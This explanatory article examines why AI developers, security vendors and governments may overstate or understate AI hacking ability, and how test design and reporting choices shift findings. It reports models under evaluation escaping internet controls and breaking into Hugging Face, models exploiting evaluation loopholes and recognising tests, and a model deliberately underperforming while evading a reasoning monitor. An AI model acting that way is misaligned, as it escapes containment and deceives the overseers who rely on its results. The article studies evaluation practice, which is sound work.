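# Incentives to overstate or understate AI offensive cyber capability

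## Who publishes findings on AI hacking ability, and what counts as overstating them

The offensive cyber capability of an AI system is its ability to find weaknesses in software or networks and use them to break in. The companies that build the most capable systems test for this ability and publish what they find, as do government institutes, intelligence agencies and computer security firms. Nearly all of them stand to gain or lose from the results. An AI company that reports that its system is very good at hacking promotes its product, but may also give a government a reason to restrict it. Debates about these findings therefore tend to turn to the publishers' motives, with some critics suspecting hype and others suspecting that the publishers are playing the danger down.

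### Flaws, exploits and uplift

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability, a software flaw that somebody could misuse, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found it. When two computers exchange data, the receiving one sends back a list of the ranges that have arrived, such as bytes 15 to 20. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each range was plausible but did not check the start. This was harmless in ordinary traffic, but an attacker could send a message with a start about two billion bytes from any real value, which made OpenBSD's arithmetic overflow, as a car's mileage counter rolls over to zero. The same number then passed two contradictory checks, and the system tried to write to a nonexistent place in memory and crashed.

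The vulnerability is the missing check, together with a second mistake that it exposed, and the exploit is the doctored message. Finding the flaw is vulnerability discovery, and turning a known flaw into a working attack is exploit development. This flaw was 27 years old when the model found it, and it was a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and that has no fix yet. Carlini and colleagues use "N-day" for a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on many machines, so attackers can still use it.

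A model may find a vulnerability without being able to exploit it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used piece of video software, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic reran the experiment. Exploits also differ in what they achieve. The OpenBSD message, for example, crashes a machine without giving the attacker control of it. A count of vulnerabilities is therefore a poor guide to how many systems a model could break into, and a reader who treats the two as the same will think the model can do more than the publisher reported.

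Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the system with people who have only a baseline, such as an internet connection, and the result depends heavily on which baseline they choose (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. This suggests large uplift for beginners, but the anecdote has no comparison group. There is also no agreed scale for uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies' safety policies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift but leave the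 meaning of those words to judgement.

### The publishers

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published most of the findings that people disputed in 2025 and 2026. AI companies have evidence that nobody else has, though each has it only for its own models. They can test a model with its safeguards switched off and see what their customers, including criminals, ask it to do.

Government institutes test AI models using access that the companies grant. The best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The public sometimes learns of their findings second-hand. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, Anthropic announced that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards on its Fable 5 model and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic chose the wording and decided to publish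 the judgement.

Intelligence and cyber agencies, such as the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warn of attacks and advise on defence. Much of their evidence is secret, and more may be in future. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the US government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. An entry in the AGORA policy database, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, lists classified benchmarking of AI models among the order's provisions.

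Security vendors, companies that sell products or services to protect computer systems, see the attacks on their customers' networks. One of the largest, CrowdStrike, reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. This figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI made the attacks possible. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, adds that most of these attacks relied on methods already in use.

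Hired evaluators are outside organisations that a company brings in to test a model or review an incident, whether for a fee or for access. OpenAI brought in several in July 2026 to review an incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models under test at the company got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a 29 July update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike was among the advisers checking its account of what the models had done, and that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, were assessing the models' behaviour.

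CrowdStrike is both a vendor with its own statistics and a reviewer of OpenAI's account. It also has ties to the companies whose models are in question. It is a launch partner in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected firms early use of Mythos Preview, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists it among the companies that may build OpenAI's models into their own security products. This doesn't discredit CrowdStrike's work, but it does mean that confirmation by an outside firm is sometimes weaker evidence than it sounds.

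### What they publish, and for whom

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to report the model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases its cyber assessment on three tests. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text. In CVE-Bench, it attacks real web applications with known vulnerabilities, without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw. In Cyber Range, it has to carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish. CVE-Bench is publicly available, but OpenAI built Cyber Range for its own use.

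OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership read such results first. They compare them with a capability threshold, the level at which the company's safety framework (its published policy on dangerous capabilities) requires further safeguards. They then decide whether the model counts as "High" in cybersecurity and what protections to release with it. Customers, journalists and regulators read the card after the company has decided to release the model.

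Threat reports are accounts of real attacks, published by a company or agency that observed them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic addressed the report to industry, government and researchers. Security teams use such reports to decide what to watch for and what to buy, and governments use them to decide whom to blame. Many threat reports include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can search their own systems for the same intruder.

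Official assessments summarise what is known for policymakers and can inform laws, budgets and export rules. The broadest is the *International AI Safety Report*, which had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The experts had full discretion over the text but much less choice of evidence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence. To show how far attackers have automated their work, they cite a developer's statement that AI did 80–90% of the effort in one intrusion. That figure comes from Anthropic's threat report, so its appearance in both reports is not independent confirmation.

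### Overstating and understating

Overstating a capability means presenting it as greater than the publisher's own evidence supports, and understating it means presenting it as smaller. A claim should be judged against the evidence the publisher held at the time, because later tests can contradict a careful claim or confirm a careless one. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level, and that it was applying the High safeguards because it could not rule the possibility out. If the model had turned out to be well short of High, the safeguards would have been unnecessary, but OpenAI would not have overstated the model's capability.

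Two documents that Anthropic published on 7 April 2026 are harder to judge. In the Project Glasswing announcement, Anthropic wrote without qualification that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. In the linked technical post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain of the severity of the thousands still awaiting disclosure. Human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and the claim of thousands depends on the remaining ratings being equally accurate. That assumption is reasonable, so the announcement's claim is only a small overstatement by the definition above, but readers who didn't follow the link would have missed the uncertainty.

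Claims of understatement have to meet the same standard. Suppose a company tries a model on a task for an afternoon with poor tools, and the model fails. The company has shown only that the model fails under those conditions. If it writes that the model cannot do the task, it has understated the capability, because it put too little effort into elicitation (the tools, prompts, time and computing budget that bring out a model's full ability) to know. Bengio and colleagues note that outside groups have reportedly drawn more cyber ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found, by giving the models better supporting software. Such a gap shows that the first tests were weak, but it shows understatement only if the company presented the weak result as the model's limit.

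### Motive, bias, error and convenient truth

An OpenAI product page for security customers advertises that the company's GPT‑5.6 Sol model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the previous model. The score helps sell the product, so OpenAI has an incentive to report a high one. That incentive is not evidence either way about how OpenAI ran the test or whether the model earned the score.

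A finding is biased when an incentive has distorted it, which can happen without anyone lying. Staff may rerun a test until they like the result, or pick the more striking of two accurate phrases for the headline. A critic who alleges bias therefore has to show that the claim doesn't match the evidence and give some reason to attribute the mismatch to the incentive, such as a run of mistakes that all benefit the publisher.

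A single overstatement may be an honest error. When Anthropic announced the espionage report on 13 November 2025, it wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, and noted the change at the bottom of the page. The original sentence overstated the attack, but the full report gives the lower rate, and a publisher trying to exaggerate would have had little reason to draw attention to the correction.

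Finally, a finding can be true and still benefit the company that publishes it. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. The finding is good advertising for OpenAI, but Mozilla has no obvious reason to make its own browser look unsafe, and it has begun releasing fixes.

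All of these publishers, including governments, gain or lose depending on the findings they publish, and most have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI hacking ability. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American success in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but the order is also meant to protect against what the industry makes.

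| Publisher | Reasons to report more capability | Reasons to report less |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Sales, investment, influence over policy | Costly safeguards, delayed releases, government restrictions |
| Security vendors | Demand for protection against AI attacks | Customers' faith in the products they already own |
| Hired evaluators | Demand for testing, public attention | Repeat work and continued access |
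| Government test institutes | Budget and standing | Dependence on access that companies grant; governments that want fast adoption |
| Intelligence and cyber agencies | Budgets and legal powers | Secrecy about their own methods; fear of causing alarm or hurting national industry |

### Main events, November 2025 to November 2026

- **13 November 2025:** Anthropic published its report on an espionage campaign run largely through Claude Code.
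- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump issued the executive order on AI innovation and security.
- **12 June 2026:** Anthropic suspended Fable 5, three days after release, when the US government imposed export controls; access returned on 1 July.
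- **July 2026:** OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **10 August 2026:** Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had reached only the High level in cybersecurity, unlike the company's Astra model.
- **5 November 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical", the level above High.

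## Testing and reporting choices that can raise or lower a finding

Anyone testing a model's hacking ability must decide which tasks to set, which version of the model to run, what tools and computing budget to give it, how many attempts to allow, and which results to present first. Most of these decisions have more than one defensible answer, so a publisher that wants a high or low score can choose the answers that favor it without writing anything false. These choices also affect scores when the publisher has no preference.

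### Which tasks

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for two sets of hacking challenges. The older challenges each test one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, up from 6 for Google's previous models. The newer challenges each simulate a whole attack, and the model solved none of the 13. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed an early-warning level but not the capability threshold itself. The simulated attacks are the more relevant test because the threshold concerns high-impact attacks. However, Google called those results preliminary and gave only the total, which doesn't show how far the model got in each attack.

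The mix of tasks within a test can affect a finding just as much. Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits in 250 trials, a rate of 72%. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, the rate of full exploits fell to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the card's charts. If partial successes are included, in which the model gained some control over the program without running its own code, the rate was 84% with the two bugs and 85.2% without them. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.6 either way, since Opus 4.6 managed almost no full exploits on the reduced set. But the figure of 181 is mostly evidence that Mythos Preview could exploit two bugs very reliably, not that it found 181 different ways to break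 in.

Safety frameworks leave companies a lot of room to choose tasks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the companies' cyber thresholds and found that many rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to empirical evidence. OpenAI's Critical level depends on attacks against "hardened" targets. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model that rating, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for AI companies, found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings are compatible only if a target can be hardened without being fully hardened, and which tasks count depends on where a company draws that line.

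### Which version of the model

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces much of this to a mix-up between two versions of the model. An early snapshot, taken before training had finished, was very close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Some of the published scores came from the early snapshot, so the sceptics weren't necessarily wrong about the model they were discussing. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the April version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all 10.

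Outside testers often get an early version of a model because they need weeks to do their work and the company is still training it. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that its external cyber results came from an early snapshot. Google's outside testers also had an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google wrote that the final version showed no material change in capability. Readers have to take Google's word for this, and the Mythos case shows that capability can change materially between the tested and final versions. A company that wanted a reassuring outside verdict could get one by giving testers an early snapshot and then releasing a stronger model. There is no sign that Anthropic had this motive, which would have been odd given that its announcement stressed how strong the model was.

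### Tools and computing budget

A model works through a harness, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. Better harnesses and longer runs tend to produce higher scores. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times to search OpenBSD for bugs. Their harness assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs, and another copy then screened the reports. The search cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. A tester who stopped after ten runs might well have missed that flaw and could have truthfully reported that the model found nothing serious.

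Budget limits can also contribute to a model's failure. In the external tests that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A larger budget might have changed the result.

Counts of vulnerabilities are especially sensitive to spending. Anthropic later wrote that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison favours the newer model, but it would measure the difference between the models only if both searches had received equal effort. Epoch AI raises the same doubt about the wider jump in reported flaws that spring, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. Older models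 might have found some of those flaws if someone had paid to run them at that scale.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, is a recent example of a testing choice that may have lowered a finding. Reflection tested Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on 50 of Irregular's capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of 1,000 commands each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. Reflection called its offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded" and rated the risk as Limited. The company used its own harness, Mirror, which it had not tuned for security work, and acknowledged that a stronger harness could raise the score materially.

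Reflection argued that better tools wouldn't change the overall picture, because Beam's success rate dropped so steeply from medium to hard challenges. The scores give some reason to doubt this. Most models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, while Beam missed five, yet Beam solved the second-highest number of hard ones. A model that fails easy tasks but solves hard ones may be having trouble with its harness or refusing some requests. One rerun with a security harness would have done much to resolve the question.

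Reflection disclosed the weakness in its test, so it didn't hide evidence of greater ability, but its conclusion is more confident than the test allows. Irregular's separate evaluation supports the conclusion for long attacks, since Beam completed none of the full scenarios. Any understatement matters more for Beam than for a model that stays on its maker's servers, because anyone who downloads Beam can build the better harness.

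### Safeguards on the model and on the target

OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's highest cyber scores with the production safeguards off, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out, and customers can't get the model in that form. This is the right setting for judging how dangerous the model would be if someone got around the safeguards, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could do. Scores taken with the safeguards on can make a capable model look weak.

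A model trained to refuse certain requests can still refuse them after the filters around it are switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that refusals can make scores understate ability. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper bound in its biology tests by counting each refusal as a success, which raised Astra's score on one virology test from 56% to 63%. Reflection reported refusals separately for some of its biology tests, but in its cyber test Beam got credit only for retrieving the hidden text, so any refusal counted as a failure.

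The target has safeguards too, and testers often remove them. Anthropic's Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, the layer that confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the program. ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 898 real flaws, switches standard protections off, while a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, leaves them on. The simulated company networks in Anthropic's external tests had no active defences. Results from targets without these safeguards are evidence of a model's skill, but weaker evidence of how it would do against a well-run organisation.

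### How many attempts

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, so its single-run score is 10%. If testers run the same model 16 times and count the task as solved when any run succeeds, its score rises to about 81%, because the chance that all 16 runs fail is 0.9^16, or about 19%, if the runs are independent.

Companies use both kinds of scoring, and a company may use both in one document. The table combines the rules that Epoch AI collected with those in Google's and Anthropic's reports.

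| Publisher and test | What counts | Score for a model with a 10% chance per run |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, capture-the-flag | Average of single runs | 10% |
| OpenAI, CVE-Bench | Average of single runs | 10% |
| Anthropic, Cybench and CyberGym | Average of single runs | 10% |
| Anthropic, SCONE-Bench | One success in 8 | 57% |
| OpenAI, capture-the-flag | One success in 12, drawn from 16 runs | 72% |
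| OpenAI, Cyber Range | One success in 16 | 81% |
| Google, "key skills" challenges | One success in 10 to 200 | 65% to almost 100% |

Headlines tend to omit the scoring rule. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* repeats OpenAI's statement that capture-the-flag success rates rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Most readers would take 76% as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but that chance could be much lower because a challenge counts as solved if any one of 12 runs succeeds. If all the challenges were equally hard for the model, an 11% chance of success per run would produce a 76% score. If the model instead solved 76% of the challenges every time and the rest never, its single-run score would also be 76%. The headline figures therefore show only that the average single-run success rate was between 11% and 76% in November and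 between 3% and 27% in August.

Extra attempts usually add less than the simple formula implies, because some tasks are easy for a model and others are close to impossible. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard, four attempts would have brought it to 96%. A model with a high best-of-many score may therefore also score well on a single run.

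Whether best-of-many or single-run scoring is fairer depends on the attack. Someone searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws can fail a thousand times in private and needs only one success, so best-of-many is realistic, as long as the result includes the cost of all the runs. An intruder in a live network may set off an alarm at the first failure, which makes the single-run figure more relevant. A company deciding whether a model might have crossed a capability threshold also has good reason to use best-of-many scoring, because it most wants to avoid missing an ability the model has.

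### Comparisons with people

Claims that a model matches an expert depend on who the expert was and how the expert's time was measured. Anthropic's system card describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. That figure is an estimate, and if it is too high, it makes the model look more capable than it is. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with early access to Mythos Preview, wrote that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. If this means one tester's year, 17 testers could have done the same work in about three weeks. The saving may well be large, but readers can't tell without knowing the size of the human team and the cost of running the models.

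### Saturated tests and remembered answers

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic gave it in each of 10 trials, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough. AI World notes that Opus 4.6 had also reached about 100%, though it needed up to 30 attempts per challenge. Saturation makes a stronger model look equal to a weaker one, and Epoch AI gives this as another reason why GPT-5.5 seemed to match the April version of Mythos Preview. A reader may also overestimate a model by taking a score of 100% for complete mastery of hacking.

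The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known software flaws, have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the software flaws in its test set allow the full exploit that the test requires. If so, GPT-6 Astra's published ExploitGym score of 42.4% would be about two thirds of the highest score possible on the full set, and a reader who didn't know about this limit would underrate the model.

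New tests don't stay useful for long. Epoch AI named ExploitBench as an unsaturated benchmark in June 2026, and by September OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 100% on it. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, calling the public tests "totally saturated". Slater's firm sells an alternative to such tests, but the scores support his claim.

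Contamination can also raise a score. If a model's training data included the solution to a task, its score may partly reflect memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. They therefore tested it mainly on zero-days, since it can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. OpenAI also published a score for Astra on a version of ExploitBench built from flaws of June to August 2026, which noze gives as 39.0%, compared with 100% on the original. Memory may explain some of that gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, because the original's creators chose flaws that they knew or strongly suspected would allow a full exploit.

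A model's own behaviour can also distort results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could cause testers to miss dangerous abilities. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had used unintended shortcuts in two of its 11 solved challenges, but kept both in the total after experts judged that the model could probably have solved them properly. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that its real scores are too low, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

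### The headline and the details behind it

A publisher writing an announcement can choose from many accurate numbers. Carlini and colleagues could have reported only that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in a run that cost under $50. They added that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. The cost of the whole search is therefore the fairer number to report.

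Reflection wrote in the body of its report that Beam was in line with comparable open-weight models rather than ahead of them, but wrote in a chart caption that it "outperforms all Western open-source models". Both statements can be true because the strongest models in the comparison were Chinese, but the first supports a low risk rating and the second helps to sell the model. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, reported its results as odds of success rather than as rates, which can make a modest difference look large. A success rate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and a rate of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so the odds more than double when the rate rises by 10 percentage points.

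Journalists can also raise or lower a finding by choosing which results to report. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that, in one round of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview surpassed earlier models but couldn't reliably attack hardened networks. An article that reported only one of these results would have been accurate but misleading.

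Security publishers also have to withhold details, because a full description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so outsiders could examine only a small selection. Carlini and colleagues described at length the ones they found particularly interesting. For some of the others, they published hashes, short codes computed from a file that can later prove the publisher had the file when the hash was published. They admit that a hash proves nothing about what the file contains. They promised to release each document once disclosure was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. This promise is a good solution because anyone can eventually check the claim.

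Until then, the claim of thousands of serious flaws depended partly on the 198 manual reviews. In those reviews, the model's severity ratings matched the experts' exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Anthropic sent the bugs it considered most severe for review, so the 198 weren't a random sample of everything the model had reported. That is a bigger concern than the sample's size, since chance would shift the 89% figure by only about four points either way. Still, Carlini and colleagues estimated over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. Together that is at least 3,000, so a third of the ratings could be too high and "thousands" would remain true.

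Readers could detect most of these effects if publishers disclosed the following:

| Choice | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Tasks | All the tests the publisher ran, why it dropped or replaced any, and results for each task |
| Model version | The date of the tested snapshot and how it differs from the released model |
| Tools and budget | The harness, the spending limit, and whether scores were still rising at the limit |
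| Safeguards | Which filters were on, how the scoring treats refusals, and which defences the target had |
| Attempts | The number of runs per task for every model, with the single-run average beside any best-of-many score |
| Human comparison | How many people, how skilled, with what tools, and whether anyone timed them |
| Saturation and contamination | The highest attainable score, and results on tasks newer than the training data |
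| Headline figure | The other results from the same test, and the total cost |
| Withheld details | How the publisher chose its examples and samples, and when outsiders can check the rest |

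## What AI companies gain by reporting strong hacking ability

Anthropic used its April 2026 launch announcement for Claude Mythos Preview both to warn the public about the model and to offer it to selected organisations. A report of strong hacking ability can bring a company customers, investors, influence over regulation and goodwill from governments. It can also win support for a safety mission that the company's staff sincerely believe in. The Mythos launch could have served all these purposes, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

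### The Mythos launch and Project Glasswing

In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It reported that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and warned that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It therefore did not plan to release Mythos Preview publicly.

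Instead, Anthropic gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing. These were 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their terms of access allowed only cybersecurity work, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

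No major developer had called a model too dangerous to release since 2019, when OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. OpenAI feared that people would use the text generator to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over nine months and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is a poor guide to Mythos, even if it now looks like a false alarm, because OpenAI was guessing at how people might use its model, whereas Anthropic could point to particular flaws that software makers had since fixed. OpenAI also had no commercial product in 2019, so sales can't explain its warning, although it raised $1 billion from Microsoft five months after issuing it.

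### Customers

A claim that AI can break into most software creates demand for security tools because it implies that attackers will soon be able to do the same. A bank that believes this has good reason to search its own code first, and the company that made the claim sells a tool for doing so. Anthropic reuses the sentence about surpassing "all but the most skilled humans" almost word for word on a page for security customers, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities available, which is also an estimate of the size of the market. The same post promoted Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code and suggests fixes.

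The $100 million in free use was generous to the partners, but it was also an inexpensive way to win customers. It came to roughly $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations, at list prices that were presumably well above Anthropic's computing costs. The company spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*, so the offer equalled about 3% of that.

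It's hard to tell how much business the launch brought in. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over the previous year, nearly twice as many as in April. Glasswing had only about 200 members, so even if all of them had joined this group, most of the roughly 900 customers added since April would have come from elsewhere. Publicity about Mythos may have helped sell Anthropic's other models, but the company was already growing very fast before the launch.

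AI companies now also use hacking scores to compare products. Anthropic's page for its current restricted model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists a score of 76.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark beside 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the comparison is nearly useless to a buyer trying to decide which model is better.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

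OpenAI sells its security models through a programme called Daybreak. In June 2026 it began letting approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 into their own products (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). In August it split access into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that block many security requests. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

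Text from the Red tier costs $75 per million tokens, compared with $30 for Blue, according to Forkast. The higher price mainly buys fewer refusals rather than greater skill. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, carried out 95% of them, while the Blue version of Sol carried out 2%. The differences in ability were smaller, and the more expensive model wasn't always better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, but Sol did best under the standard rules of ExploitBench, the harder of the two exploit benchmarks. OpenAI also reported that Sol scored higher on a test of finding flaws and writing them up.

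This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to describe hacking ability as dangerous. The danger justifies strict limits on the ordinary model, and the stricter those limits are, the more a professional will pay for an exemption. The premium may also cover the cost of vetting customers, monitoring their use and accepting some liability for what they do. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown showing how much of the premium is profit.

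On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber with its "Critical" rating. Some of the launch results again reflected what each model was permitted to do. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue access, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI also advertised a 51% relative improvement on ExploitGym, from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber to 48.5%. That figure is accurate, but it makes the launch look like a bigger step than it was, because Astra had already scored 42.4%. If OpenAI ran both tests under similar conditions, the new model improved on Astra's score by only about 14%.

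The rating itself is harder to dismiss as advertising. OpenAI's framework requires it to rate a model before release, so a rating and a launch will nearly always coincide. In August OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High and wrote that the model's improvements were not enough for Critical, although a Critical rating would have made the product sound more powerful. By then it had also told the public that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI announced this the day after reaching the conclusion and gave transparency as its reason. Customers also learned from the announcement that a much stronger model was coming, and OpenAI's conduct does not show whether transparency or marketing mattered more.

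### Investors

Investors in an AI company are betting that it can stay ahead of its competitors. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes the pessimistic view, in which companies lose billions of dollars building leading models that cheaper rivals, mostly Chinese, soon copy by training on their output. A company gives investors a reason to doubt this view when it reports a hacking ability nobody else has, in a model that few people can use and therefore copy. If investors believe the report, they will pay more for the company's shares.

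Anthropic's fundraising closely followed the Mythos launch. In late May it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 1 June, eight weeks after the launch, it filed confidentially for a public share offering. It filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering and a concurrent private share sale raised more than $107 billion, the most in history, and valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

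The founders had a large personal stake in the result. They sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, for about $1.9 billion. Each of the seven had held over 200 million shares before the offering, so a one-dollar change in the share price was worth more than $200 million to each founder.

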